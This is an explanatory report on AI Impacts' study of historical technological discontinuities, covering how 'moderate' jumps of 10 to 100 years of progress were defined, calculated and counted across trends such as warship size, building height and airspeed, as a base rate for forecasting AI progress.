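# AI Impacts' "moderate discontinuity": technological jumps worth 10 to 100 years of progress

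## What AI Impacts measured and how it defines a moderate discontinuity

A moderate discontinuity is a sudden advance in a technology, worth between 10 and 100 years of progress at its previous rate. The term comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2020 the group searched the history of ship sizes, building heights, explosives, superconductors and other technologies for jumps of this size or bigger. It called jumps worth 100 years or more "large". The project's main authors, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to know how common such jumps had been, as a starting point for guessing whether one would happen in AI.

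### Why look at old technologies

Grace (2015) introduced the project with the example of explosives. A weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and, with the first nuclear weapons a decade later, about nine thousand. Grace estimated that this jump was worth roughly 6,000 years of progress, and AI Impacts later raised the estimate to about 7,000. Some observers expected a comparable leap in AI because one good idea can transform software, and a new algorithm can be used without building a factory. Intelligence might also have only a few simple ingredients, and AI systems might start to improve themselves.

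Whether those observers are right affects what evidence is worth collecting now. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can track the performance of current systems, or the rate at which machines replace workers, and extrapolate. These indicators are much less useful if the important progress will come abruptly. Abrupt progress could also affect who ends up with power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area) lists two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single deployment of AI that matters more than the rest.

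The history of ships and bridges can inform predictions about AI by providing a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts explains that the frequency of jumps in other technologies gives a first expectation for AI, which evidence specific to AI then raises or lowers. The past cases might also provide some of that evidence, if jumps turned out to be more common in the circumstances people cite when they predict one for AI.

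Grace later said in an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), that the historical work bears mainly on the period before AI can contribute much to AI research. Runaway self-improvement would be strange enough that Grace would not dismiss it merely because other technologies lack big jumps. But for it to start suddenly, AI's usefulness to researchers must already have gone from poor to very good in a short time, and the history of other technologies provides some evidence of how often that kind of change happens.

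### From a bounty to 38 trends

AI Impacts posted its first list, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), on the last day of 2014. In August 2015 it offered strangers between $50 and $500 for each good addition (AI Impacts 2015). At the time it knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. It already measured size in years of progress at past rates, and it described the ideal entry as more than 20 times a normal year's progress, arriving in under a year. While the offer was open, the journalist Jeremy Hsu reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* the two thresholds that AI Impacts kept, which were more than 10 years of progress for a moderate discontinuity and more than 100 for a large one. AI Impacts therefore set its thresholds before it had most of its data, which makes it unlikely that it chose them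 to suit the results.

The bounty closed in November 2016. The researchers also asked questions on Facebook and Quora, received private suggestions and searched images for abrupt-looking graphs. This gave them around ninety candidates, about fifty of which they never investigated or never finished investigating. In 2019 they went back over the case studies to make the methods more consistent. Grace (2020) announced the results that April in *Discontinuous progress in history*. They covered 38 trends (records of one measured quantity over time) and 63 events (the ships, buildings, weapons or discoveries behind jumps). The sample was not random, because people had mostly suggested technologies they suspected had jumped.

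### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure as it stood in December 2019.

AI Impacts' researchers first chose a quantity to measure. For cotton gins, the machines that take the seeds out of cotton, they could use pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of workers injured. The same machine might be a leap on one of these measures and unremarkable on another. The choice depended a good deal on what data the researchers could find. They avoided quantities that nobody cares about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square) and near-copies of quantities they already knew to contain a jump. Where sources gave a range, they recorded the level they were confident the technology had reached, so "10 to 12" was recorded as 10.

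Next comes the previous rate. For each data point, the researchers took the average pace of progress between the point just before it and some earlier point, which need not be the first in the record. They used only the two end points of the chosen stretch and did not fit a line through everything in between. They then divided the new progress by this rate to turn it into years, and subtracted the years that had actually gone by:

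size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ previous rate − years since last value

AI Impacts illustrates this with a quantity that was at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since 5 years have passed, the new point is a 95-year discontinuity. Equivalently, the old trend would have reached 610 by now and needed another 95 years to reach 800.

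The subtraction puts the jump just under 100 years, which makes it moderate rather than large. The calculation measures how many years early the progress came, and that is the number to compare with the thresholds. The group's short definition of a large discontinuity, at least 100 years of progress at previous rates on one occasion, would seem to include this case because it doesn't mention the subtraction.

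For exponential growth, the method uses logarithms of the raw values, which amounts to counting doublings instead of units. Explosive power per unit of weight, for example, had doubled less than twice in about 1,100 years, or more than 550 years per doubling. The first nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings at once, hence the figure of over 6,000 years. Grace describes explosives as going from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, on a scale where TNT is 1, and then to about 4,500. If the earlier growth were treated as linear, at 1.5 units per thousand years, that jump would be worth some three million years.

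### Rules that shape the result

Nuclear weapons count as a large discontinuity on either curve. The conventions for calculating the previous rate of progress matter more for moderate discontinuities than for the famous cases, because a modest change in that rate can reduce a 15-year jump to less than 10 years.

The researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they generally didn't look for a better fit. They tended to call a curve linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases. The choice of curve can change the result. Measured against the usual curves, the record of Royal Navy warship size contains a series of jumps of between 10 and 100 years. But a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a fixed date, fits the record closely, and AI Impacts found no discontinuities when measuring against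 it. How the history is divided into trends can matter as much as the choice of curve. Land speed records contain no discontinuities if one treats the whole history as a single linear trend, but four, of 12 to 25 years each, if one breaks it into several.

When progress sped up, the researchers kept measuring against the old, slower rate for the first two points of the faster period and started a new trend only at the third. A lasting acceleration can therefore show up as two discontinuities in a row. This seems a reasonable way to avoid overreacting to a single outlier, but it means that some discontinuities in the data mark the start of a faster period more than an isolated leap.

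A data point also needs at least two earlier points to have a score, since otherwise there is no previous rate. The researchers left out points where they suspected that earlier records were missing or where the value was too uncertain. Sometimes they could still draw a conclusion despite missing records. For instance, they had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they had one for Royal Navy ships, and they knew that a navy ship had recently been the largest afloat. The overall record can never be below the navy's, and the two were equal at that date, so the overall record cannot have risen faster than the navy's up to then. The researchers could therefore count the steamship *Great Eastern* as a discontinuity.

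AI Impacts' measure does not count a jump that only returns a quantity to its past trend. If the quantity in the example had stood still for 100 years and then gained 200 units overnight, the discontinuity would be 100 years of progress minus the 100 years elapsed, or zero, even though people at the time would probably have called it a jump.

The researchers also excluded first appearances. In AI Impacts' example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because there had been no progress in all of history before then, that single step counts as infinitely many years of progress. Presumably every quantity that begins at zero does this once. Counting such cases would obscure the jumps in quantities that were already improving, which AI Impacts thought were much rarer.

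The rules do not specify how fast a jump has to be. Grace told AXRP that the definition is "kind of vague" because it is unclear what counts as progress happening in one go, and was open to other versions, such as checking a quantity every ten minutes. The time a jump can take depends mostly on the spacing of the data. Data points for book production are 50 or 100 years apart, so a "sudden" rise may have taken several generations. For pellets shot into space in 1957, however, the researchers chose to use the altitude after one day.

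### Robust and non-robust jumps

Many of the discontinuities this arithmetic produces would not surprise anyone looking at the graph, because the previous rate is a best guess and the data sometimes support it poorly. Suppose the early data in the 600-to-800 example were so scattered that the rate might have been anything from 2 to 20 units a year. The jump would be 95 years at the lowest rate but only 5 years at the highest, which is too small to count. The best guess might still be 2, but a new point well above that line would be weak evidence that anything unusual had happened. Sparse data cause a similar problem, because two or three points are enough to draw a line but show almost nothing about how far new points normally stray from it.

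For this reason, a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls the discontinuities that passed this test "robust". There is no formula for the judgement, which Grace describes as personal. Grace notes that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump has to be to fall clearly outside it. Grace expected that more careful work could change the list of robust events by one or two, and would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

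Size and robustness are separate tests, so there are four possible results, and the data contain examples of each:

| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** (10 to 100 years) | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956: 19 years ahead in airspeed | First copper-oxide superconductor, 1986: 26 years ahead in operating temperature |
| **Large** (100 years or more) | First nuclear weapons, 1945: about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power by weight | Argon flash lamp, 1943: about 1,000 years ahead in light intensity |

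"Moderate" refers only to how many years of progress a jump was worth, not to whether it was robust. The argon flash's jump was about fifty times the size of the Fairey Delta 2's, but it is the less convincing discontinuity. AI Impacts calls any moderate or large jump "substantial", robust or not. These terms can be confusing because AI Impacts lists its cases under only three headings: large and robust, moderate and robust, and non-robust. The non-robust group includes both jumps of 15 years and jumps of over a thousand.

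### The cut-offs at 10 and 100 years

AI Impacts states the two thresholds without arguing for them, and they are probably best read as round numbers on a scale that runs into the thousands. It gives the lower threshold as "more than ten years" in one place and "at least ten" in another. In practice a score of exactly 10 was enough, as with the steamship *Oregon*'s Atlantic crossing in 1884. Grace defends the project's imprecision on the grounds that it is concerned with "the rough landscape of very large effects", where small ambiguities seldom matter. This defence is fair for nuclear weapons but less convincing near the 10-year threshold, where a slightly different reading of the trend can change whether a jump counts as a discontinuity at all.

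In 2018, AI Impacts used computer chess as an example of a discontinuity, citing a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. But under the 10-year minimum used in its 2020 results, chess has no discontinuities.

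## The events placed in the 10-to-100-year class

AI Impacts counts a jump once for every trend it appears in, so one ship can account for two entries, one for its cargo capacity and one for its weight. The moderate class has 49 entries. Six are robust and come from five events: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009).

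### The five robust events

HMS *Warrior* and its sister ship *Black Prince* were the first warships with both armour plating and an iron hull. Britain built them in response to the French *Gloire*, which had armour but a wooden hull. *Warrior* measured 6,039 tons in "builder's old measurement", which estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width, while the largest earlier ship in the Royal Navy record measured 4,236. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts *Warrior* 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage. Because that measurement could mislead when ships changed shape, the researchers also looked at displacement, a ship's actual weight, and found *Warrior* 59 years ahead.

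Iron probably explains the jump. The wooden frigate *Mersey*, launched two years earlier and smaller than *Warrior*, was so long that the strain opened its seams. But McTavish, in *Building a Warrior*, dates the Navy's move from wood to iron to 1845 to 1860, so the work had been going on for about fifteen years before it produced a jump in this record.

The Eiffel Tower was 300 metres tall, 131 metres taller than the Washington Monument, which had taken the record five years before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks four records: the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built (which excludes masts supported by guy wires), the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, and the tallest building ever built. The tower is a moderate discontinuity only in the record of freestanding structures still standing, where it was worth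 54 years of progress.

The Burj Khalifa, an 828-metre skyscraper in Dubai, was a 90-year jump in building height. It beat the previous tallest building, Taipei 101, by 319 metres. Among freestanding structures, it was a jump of only 32 years over the all-time record and 35 years over the record for structures still standing, and the researchers judged neither jump robust. The previous freestanding record, 553 metres, dated from 1975, so there was no recent progress to compare the new tower with.

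In October 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to fire centimetre-sized pellets away from the Earth. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), at least one apparently went into orbit around the sun, which would make it the first man-made object to do so. The pellets carried no instruments, so the record altitude is an estimate of 864,000 kilometres, based on travelling at 10 kilometres a second for one day. That is more than 600 times the previous record, but it counts as only 35 years of progress because rockets had already raised the record about sixteenfold in the previous 15 years. If the pellets' whole eventual distance counted as a single jump, it would be worth 66 years, still a moderate discontinuity. Grace points out that the pellets would have been less surprising to someone who followed only liquid-fuel rockets instead of every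 kind of object.

The Fairey Delta 2 was a British single-seat jet. On 10 March 1956 the test pilot Peter Twiss flew it at 1,132 mph. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes this as more than 300 mph above the old record, which an American F-100 Super Sabre had set the year before. AI Impacts treated airspeed as a linear trend running from 6.8 mph in December 1903 to the Super Sabre's 822.1 mph in August 1955:

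previous rate = (822.1 − 6.8) ÷ 51.7 years ≈ 15.8 mph per year

size of jump = (1,132 − 822.1) ÷ 15.8 − 0.55 years since the last record ≈ 19 years

This 19-year jump is the smallest of the robust entries, but it follows sixty earlier records, so a single gain of 310 mph stands out clearly. Calling it robust is still a little hard to reconcile with the researchers' judgement of the KVLY-TV mast of 1963, which was 20 years ahead in structure height. They found the mast's jump surprising but too small to call robust. A better reason for treating the two differently may be that the mast's trend had only ten data points.

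The pace of progress after these jumps also varied. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) found that the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. By contrast, The B1M's *Will there ever be another world’s tallest building* describes a race for height that cooled after 2010, with the Burj Khalifa keeping its title for more than a decade.

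### The 43 non-robust entries

| Trend | Entries, with years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| Royal Navy ship tonnage | *Royal Sovereign* 1701 (11), *Royal George* 1756 (13), *Britannia* 1762 (10), *Ville de Paris* 1795 (31), *Hibernia* 1804 (25), *Queen* 1839 (41), *Duke of Wellington* 1852 (41), *Victoria* 1859 (11), *Minotaur* 1863 (13), *Inflexible* 1876 (33) |
| Royal Navy ship displacement | *Victory* 1765 (10), *Hibernia* (17), *Queen* (35), *Duke of Wellington* (25), *Howe* 1860 (30), *Minotaur* (23), *Inflexible* (14) |
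| Heights (four trends) | Empire State Building 1931 (19 in each of three trends, 10 among buildings), KVLY-TV mast 1963 (20), Taipei 101 2004 (13), Burj Khalifa 2009 (32 and 35) |
| Atlantic crossing speed (two trends) | *Oregon* 1884 (10), Focke-Wulf Condor 1938 (19) and Lockheed Constellation 1945 (25), each in both trends; Concorde (19) and SR-71 (21), for passengers only |
| Superconducting temperature | Niobium nitride 1941 (14), first copper oxide 1986 (26), a bismuth copper oxide 1988 (10) |
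| Longest bridge span | Niagara Clifton Bridge 1869 (14), Akashi Kaikyo Bridge 1998 (56) |
| Slow light | 1995 (22), 1999 (37) |
| Other | Whitney's cotton gin 1793 (23), V-2 rocket 1944 (11), books produced in the 1200s (23) |

Royal Navy ships make up 17 of the 43 events. Counting *Warrior*, the tonnage trend has eleven jumps among about two dozen ships, and it is hard to regard nearly every second ship as a surprise. A more natural reading is that ship size was growing at an accelerating pace that neither a straight line nor an exponential curve captured. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in *Ville de Paris*, *Hibernia* or *Queen*, which fits this reading. *Duke of Wellington*, however, was the Navy's first steam-powered ship of the line, and its builders cut the unfinished hull apart and lengthened it by 30 feet as part of the conversion to steam.

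Some entries are in the class only because of rounding. The Empire State Building's score among buildings is 9.64 years, which AI Impacts reports as 10. Two ships also reach 10 years only through rounding. *Britannia* comes to 9.6 years and *Victory* to 9.5 (calculated here from AI Impacts' data), and AI Impacts leaves *Victory* out of its own list of displacement jumps. Under a strict 10-year minimum, the two ships would drop out, but the Empire State Building would stay because of its other three entries.

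The skyscraper cases were usually doubtful because the trend was unclear. The Empire State Building beat a record only about a year old by 62 metres, but new buildings were breaking the record in quick succession at the time, by widely varying margins.

Three of the Atlantic crossings appear in both the passenger and the weapon-delivery trends, because until the late 1950s the fastest passenger ships and planes were also the fastest way to deliver a weapon. AI Impacts counts a crossing as a passenger crossing if a living person made it or could have made it. The steamship *Oregon* raised the record from about 17 to 18.6 knots, which is perhaps no more than the normal scatter between records. The Condor and the Constellation were much faster than anything before them, but the trend had effectively restarted with the first non-stop flight in 1919, and the researchers had only two or three points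 to judge the new pace from. They found Concorde and the SR-71, an American spy plane, more surprising. But the record before Concorde's was 15 years old, and speeds could have risen gradually in between without anyone setting a record.

The first copper-oxide superconductor was a scientific shock, but it raised the temperature record only from 23 to 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), against an uneven earlier trend. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the discovery won a Nobel Prize. A related material made a much larger jump the following year, to 93 kelvin. The bismuth compound of 1988 then added 12 kelvin to a trend that the jump to 93 had just disrupted.

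The record of bridge spans is sparse and irregular, and the researchers thought even the jump to Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, whose main span is about 1,900 feet longer than the previous record, could be normal variation. The slow-light entries track the group index, which is how many times slower light travels through a material than through a vacuum. Physicists raised it from 165 to 3,000 in 1995 and to 17.6 million in 1999, when light moved at about 17 metres a second. These gains are enormous, but there were only a handful of earlier measurements to compare them with.

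Eli Whitney's cotton gin raised output from about 125 to 333 pounds per worker per day. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts this jump at 10 to 25 years of progress. It also finds two obscure earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, that look like jumps of over a thousand years each. The researchers suspected that these apparent jumps reflect missing records. If so, the unrecorded machines could also change the trend that makes Whitney's gin look like a jump.

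### Where the trend starts

The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the starting point used to calculate the previous rate of progress, as it does for the Eiffel Tower. For the tallest structures ever built, AI Impacts measured that rate from a 5-metre structure in 10,000 BC to the 169-metre Washington Monument in 1884. The record rose by about 1.4 centimetres a year over that period, so the tower's extra 131 metres put it 9,449 years ahead of that trend.

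The record for structures still standing has a different history because it fell when several tall church spires were damaged and not replaced, and only later began to climb again. AI Impacts measured the recent trend from 1874, when the tallest freestanding structure was St Nikolai, a 147-metre church. The record rose 22 metres over the next ten years, or 2.2 metres a year. Against that trend, the same 131-metre jump put the tower only 54 years ahead.

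The tower is therefore a large discontinuity in one record and a moderate one in another, and only the moderate one is robust. The large one is in the all-time record, which had too little recent progress to define a trend that the tower could clearly break. The researchers noted that the 54-year figure for the moderate one is also somewhat questionable, because it depends on four data points.

A case that AI Impacts added after its 2020 results has the same problem. *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) counts Yuri Gagarin's flight of April 1961, which reached 327 kilometres, as a robust jump of 23 years over the trend for rocket planes. But one of those planes, the X-15, had recently been improving faster than its predecessors, and measured against the X-15's trend alone, Gagarin's flight was only 5 years early. The study uses the longer trend because the X-15 had set just two records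 by then, one of them only two weeks before the flight.

### Which curve the trend follows

The other choice is between a linear and an exponential trend. The table shows AI Impacts' figure for each robust moderate entry and seven of the robust large events, next to the size of the same jump under the other trend.

| Event | AI Impacts' figure, in years | On the other curve (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
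| *Warrior*, tonnage | 77 (exponential) | 148 (linear) |
| *Warrior*, displacement | 59 (exponential) | 108 (linear) |
| Eiffel Tower, structures still standing | 54 (linear) | 36 (exponential) |
| Fairey Delta 2 | 19 (linear) | 3 (exponential) |
| Pellets, after one day | 35 (exponential) | about 10,000 (linear) |
| Burj Khalifa, buildings | 90 (linear) | 41 (exponential) |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,083 (linear) | 203 (exponential) |
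| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1,329 (linear) | 12 (exponential) |
| First intercontinental missile | 524 (linear) | 28 (exponential) |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 (linear) | 101 (exponential) |
| Paris Gun | 227 (linear) | 60 (exponential) |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 140 (linear) | 33 (exponential) |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 (linear) | 54 (exponential) |

Of the five robust moderate events, only the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa are moderate on both curves. The other three classifications depend on which curve is used, and one curve is sometimes more plausible than the other. When the researchers averaged the results from both, they gave the exponential curve a weight of only 10 per cent for airspeed, so the 3-year figure for the Fairey Delta 2 deserves little attention. For *Warrior* they gave the exponential curve 80 to 85 per cent, which favours the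 moderate figures over the large ones.

The non-robust entries shift at least as much. On an exponential trend, the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge is about 9 years ahead instead of 56, and Concorde is about two years late. On a linear trend, the 1999 slow-light result is about 196,000 years ahead instead of 37 (new figures calculated here).

*Warrior* would fall outside the class if measured against the hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy record. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a roughly straight line and reaches zero, meaning infinite tonnage, in about 1869. *Warrior* was nine years ahead of this curve, just under the ten-year minimum. No ship launched in 1860 could have been further ahead, because the curve implies that a ship of any size was due by 1869. The SS *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks in the same way, from about 400 years to 11 in tonnage or 13 in displacement.

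The hyperbola is more informative about the earlier ships. *Ville de Paris* and *Queen* sailed decades before 1869, so they could have scored well over 10 years, but on this curve they do not. This supports the idea that their apparent jumps came from steady acceleration. The results for *Warrior* and the *Great Eastern* mostly reflect how close they were to 1869, when the curve had to fail. AI Impacts could offer no reason why ship sizes should follow a hyperbola.

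Grace also classifies *Warrior* inconsistently in the announcement of the 2020 results, first listing it among the robust moderate events and later calling it a "non-robustly discontinuous earlier ship" designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the *Great Eastern*. The later remark is probably a slip. In the project's data, *Warrior* is a clear but small break in both trends, and it came two years after the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts connects its design with John Scott Russell, Brunel's partner on the *Great Eastern*, not with Brunel.

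The ten robust large events are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun from the First World War), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7. AI Impacts had already measured the pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons against exponential trends. Five of the other seven become moderate when measured against an exponential trend, and the non-stop flight stays in the large class by about a year.

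Some of these reclassifications are more believable than others. The second telegraph falls from 1,329 years to 12 because the exponential trend includes the first telegraph, which had raised the speed of a short message about thirtyfold eight years earlier. Based on that one jump, the trend implies that message speeds would keep doubling about every three years. The missile's exponential trend similarly comes from a few years of rapid improvement in aircraft, and the researchers gave that curve a weight of only 20 per cent. They gave the exponential curve for the Paris Gun 48 per cent, so they considered it about equally likely that the gun was 227 years ahead or 60.

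## How often moderate discontinuities occurred

On the curves that AI Impacts chose, the 38 trends contain 88 discontinuities, and a little over half of them are moderate.

| | Moderate | Large | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 49 | 39 | 88 |
| Robust entries | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Events | 35 | 29 | 63 |
| Events with a robust entry | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Trends with an entry | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Trends with a robust entry | 6 | 12 | 16 |

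The events add up to 64 instead of 63 because the Eiffel Tower has entries in both classes. AI Impacts did not publish the two trend counts in the moderate column. Those counts, and the finer breakdowns of moderate entries below, were counted for this report from AI Impacts' summary spreadsheet. By these counts, 39 per cent of the trends had at least one moderate discontinuity and 16 per cent had a robust one.

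Splitting the land speed record into several linear trends would add four moderate entries to these totals. AI Impacts' own counts also differ in places. For example, it reports eight discontinuities in bridge spans on its main page but lists five in its spreadsheet. Grace points out that anyone can inflate the number of entries by defining more trends that are similar to each other. Grace therefore prefers to count events when the absolute number matters, and to use the number of entries only relative to the number of trends.

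### Why so few are robust

Only six of the 49 moderate entries (12 per cent) are robust, compared with 36 per cent of the large ones. Most moderate jumps are near the low end of the 10-to-100-year range, with a median of 21 years. In 26 cases the new record beat the old one by less than 25 per cent, whereas all six robust entries beat it by at least 31 per cent.

A small gain is hard to tell apart from the usual scatter between records, but a larger one can stand out even when the trend is messy. All five moderate entries above 50 years are robust except the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge. Among the other 44 moderate entries, only the Fairey Delta 2 and the pellets are robust.

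Even among the 39 large discontinuities, 25 failed the robustness test. Many of them come from old, slow trends with few records, where a tiny gain can equal more than a century of progress. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then standing by about two metres, which the method counts as 138 years of progress. The Washington Monument beat the all-time record by nine metres, which counts as 106 years. Neither is robust, and both would have been moderate if earlier progress had been somewhat faster.

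### Where the moderate entries are concentrated

Two trends, the tonnage and the displacement of Royal Navy ships, account for 19 of the 49 moderate entries. The average is 1.3 moderate entries per trend with these two included and 0.8 without them. Of the 15 trends that had a moderate jump, 12 had at least two, but no trend had more than one robust moderate jump.

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not the main point of the activity, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" comes close to measuring the main point, such as cotton ginned per worker for a cotton gin. A "value proxy" also accounts for costs. AI Impacts also distinguished trends in usable products from trends in basic physical quantities, whole industries or society.

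Of the 38 trends, the 16 that concern product features account for 41 of the 49 moderate entries, and the other 22 account for the remaining eight. The gap is smaller without the two navy trends, but product-feature trends still average 1.6 moderate entries each, compared with about 0.4 for the rest.

Grace asks whether jumps happen more easily in quantities that few people are directly trying to improve, but leaves the question open. The altitude record fits the idea, because people fired guns and rockets upward for various other purposes. Grace suggests that changing demand for those purposes may have driven the record more than technical progress did. A height could have been reachable for years before anyone had a reason to send something there.

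All ten trends that looked linear at some points and exponential at others had discontinuities. According to Grace, the 20 trends that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of this difference is probably due to fitting the wrong curve, as with the navy ships.

Forty-two of the 49 moderate entries date from after 1800. Grace found the same skew toward later dates in the full dataset and noted that better records could explain it. Progress has also sped up since 1800, but the rate of discontinuities has not obviously risen in that time. Seven of the nine robust discontinuities since 1900, moderate or large, had happened by 1960.

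### The published rates cover only large robust jumps

AI Impacts gives rates for large robust discontinuities, but its summary has no matching figures for moderate ones. On average, a trend had one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. About 1.4 per cent of new data points were large robust discontinuities, and these produced about 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend. Among trends that had at least one, the figures rise to two per thousand years, 4.9 per cent of data points and 38 per cent of progress.

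The averaging method also affects the yearly rate. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged them, so a trend covering a few decades counts as much as one covering 12,000 years. If one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had a single jump in 12,000, the mean of their rates would be about 0.5 per cent a year, but pooling them would give two jumps in 12,100 years, or under 0.02 per cent a year. AI Impacts also reports a pooled rate of about 0.02 per cent a year, without specifying the class of discontinuity, and warns that thousands of early years with poor data strongly affect it.

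A single yearly rate for moderate discontinuities would probably not be very useful. The rate varies so much from one trend to another that an average would mostly reflect which trends the researchers included. Royal Navy tonnage had 11 moderate discontinuities in the 239 years to 1876, or about one every 22 years. Airspeed had one in 73 years, and computer chess had none in 34.

### Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

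Grace noticed that discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The exception is probably land speed, where progress went from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

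If discontinuities are linked to periods of faster progress, someone who has just seen a discontinuity should expect more fast progress. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it. Another reason for caution is that some of the overlap is automatic, because AI Impacts measures the first two points of a faster period against the old rate.

The other reason is that the 14-in-15 figure starts from changes of pace, whereas a person who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps lead to faster growth. At least 6 of the 20 trends with discontinuities had no sharp change of pace coinciding with a discontinuity. The figure also covers discontinuities of every size. Among the robust moderate ones, the Fairey Delta 2 came just before a period of much faster growth in airspeed, while a lull followed the Burj Khalifa.

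### Trends chosen because they looked abrupt

The sample was skewed toward suspected jumps, so these frequencies don't describe technology in general. AI Impacts offers its results only as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump.

The bound is loose partly because some errors work in the opposite direction. The researchers studied certain trends over short periods only, and may have missed jumps outside them. The effect of selection is also harder to judge for moderate discontinuities, because people mostly suggested cases they suspected were large. The researchers often found moderate ones incidentally, when they applied the calculation to every point in a record. For example, they used the navy data as a proxy for the size of all ships when assessing the *Great Eastern*, and those data produced more than a third of the moderate discontinuities. Still, a quantity prone to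 large jumps may well be prone to smaller ones, and ten of the 15 trends with a moderate discontinuity also have a large one.

Grace was surprised by how many discontinuities the project found. Early suggestions had often turned out not to be discontinuous, which Grace took as a sign that discontinuities were rare. Later the researchers found many where they had not been looking, and Grace concluded that the early searches had been ineffective. Grace lists what a more random sample would look like as an open question.

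### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere's *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020) used a sample that was closer to random. Sempere, who had earlier investigated ship sizes independently of AI Impacts, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind. Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity.

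Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 technologies showed a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which gives a first estimate that 24 per cent of technologies have a big discontinuity. The big ones include aviation, printing, radar, the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA) and the transistor, though Sempere marked the transistor only as a "maybe".

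Sempere labelled another nine technologies "medium", including glass, railways and the steam engine, but the label does not mean a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress. Glass received it because the industrial revolution made glass much cheaper and faster to produce. Sempere did not calculate earlier rates of progress or how many years of progress each jump represented, so the sample cannot provide the missing base rate for moderate discontinuities.

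Sempere used a sample of 50 technologies to estimate how common large robust discontinuities are. AI Impacts had found at least one in 32 per cent of its trends, so Sempere assumed that about a third of the sample's 12 big cases would qualify after a thorough investigation. That gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8 per cent, which Sempere rounded to roughly 10. Sempere thought the robustness test was too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. But Sempere also suspected that a person interested in discontinuities would see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

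Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to have its first big jump. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. This matches AI Impacts' rate for large robust jumps, but Sempere did not put much weight on it because printing, aviation and others have such long prehistories. The average falls to 88 years, or roughly 1 per cent a year, if printing is left out and the count starts in 1750 or at the technology's start, whichever is later. That rate applies only to technologies that have a big jump. Multiplying it by the 10 per cent chance of having a large robust one gives about 0.1 per cent a year.

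A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that the 10 per cent might be too high. The 32 per cent was the share of strong candidates that passed every later test, and Sempere's big cases were roughly equivalent to strong candidates. Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' case studies. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. Three in seven is more than a third, so this alone would raise the estimate slightly. But some of the categories were as wide as robotics, and a category containing many technologies could easily include one jump even if jumps are rare, so the chance for any single technology should be substantially lower.

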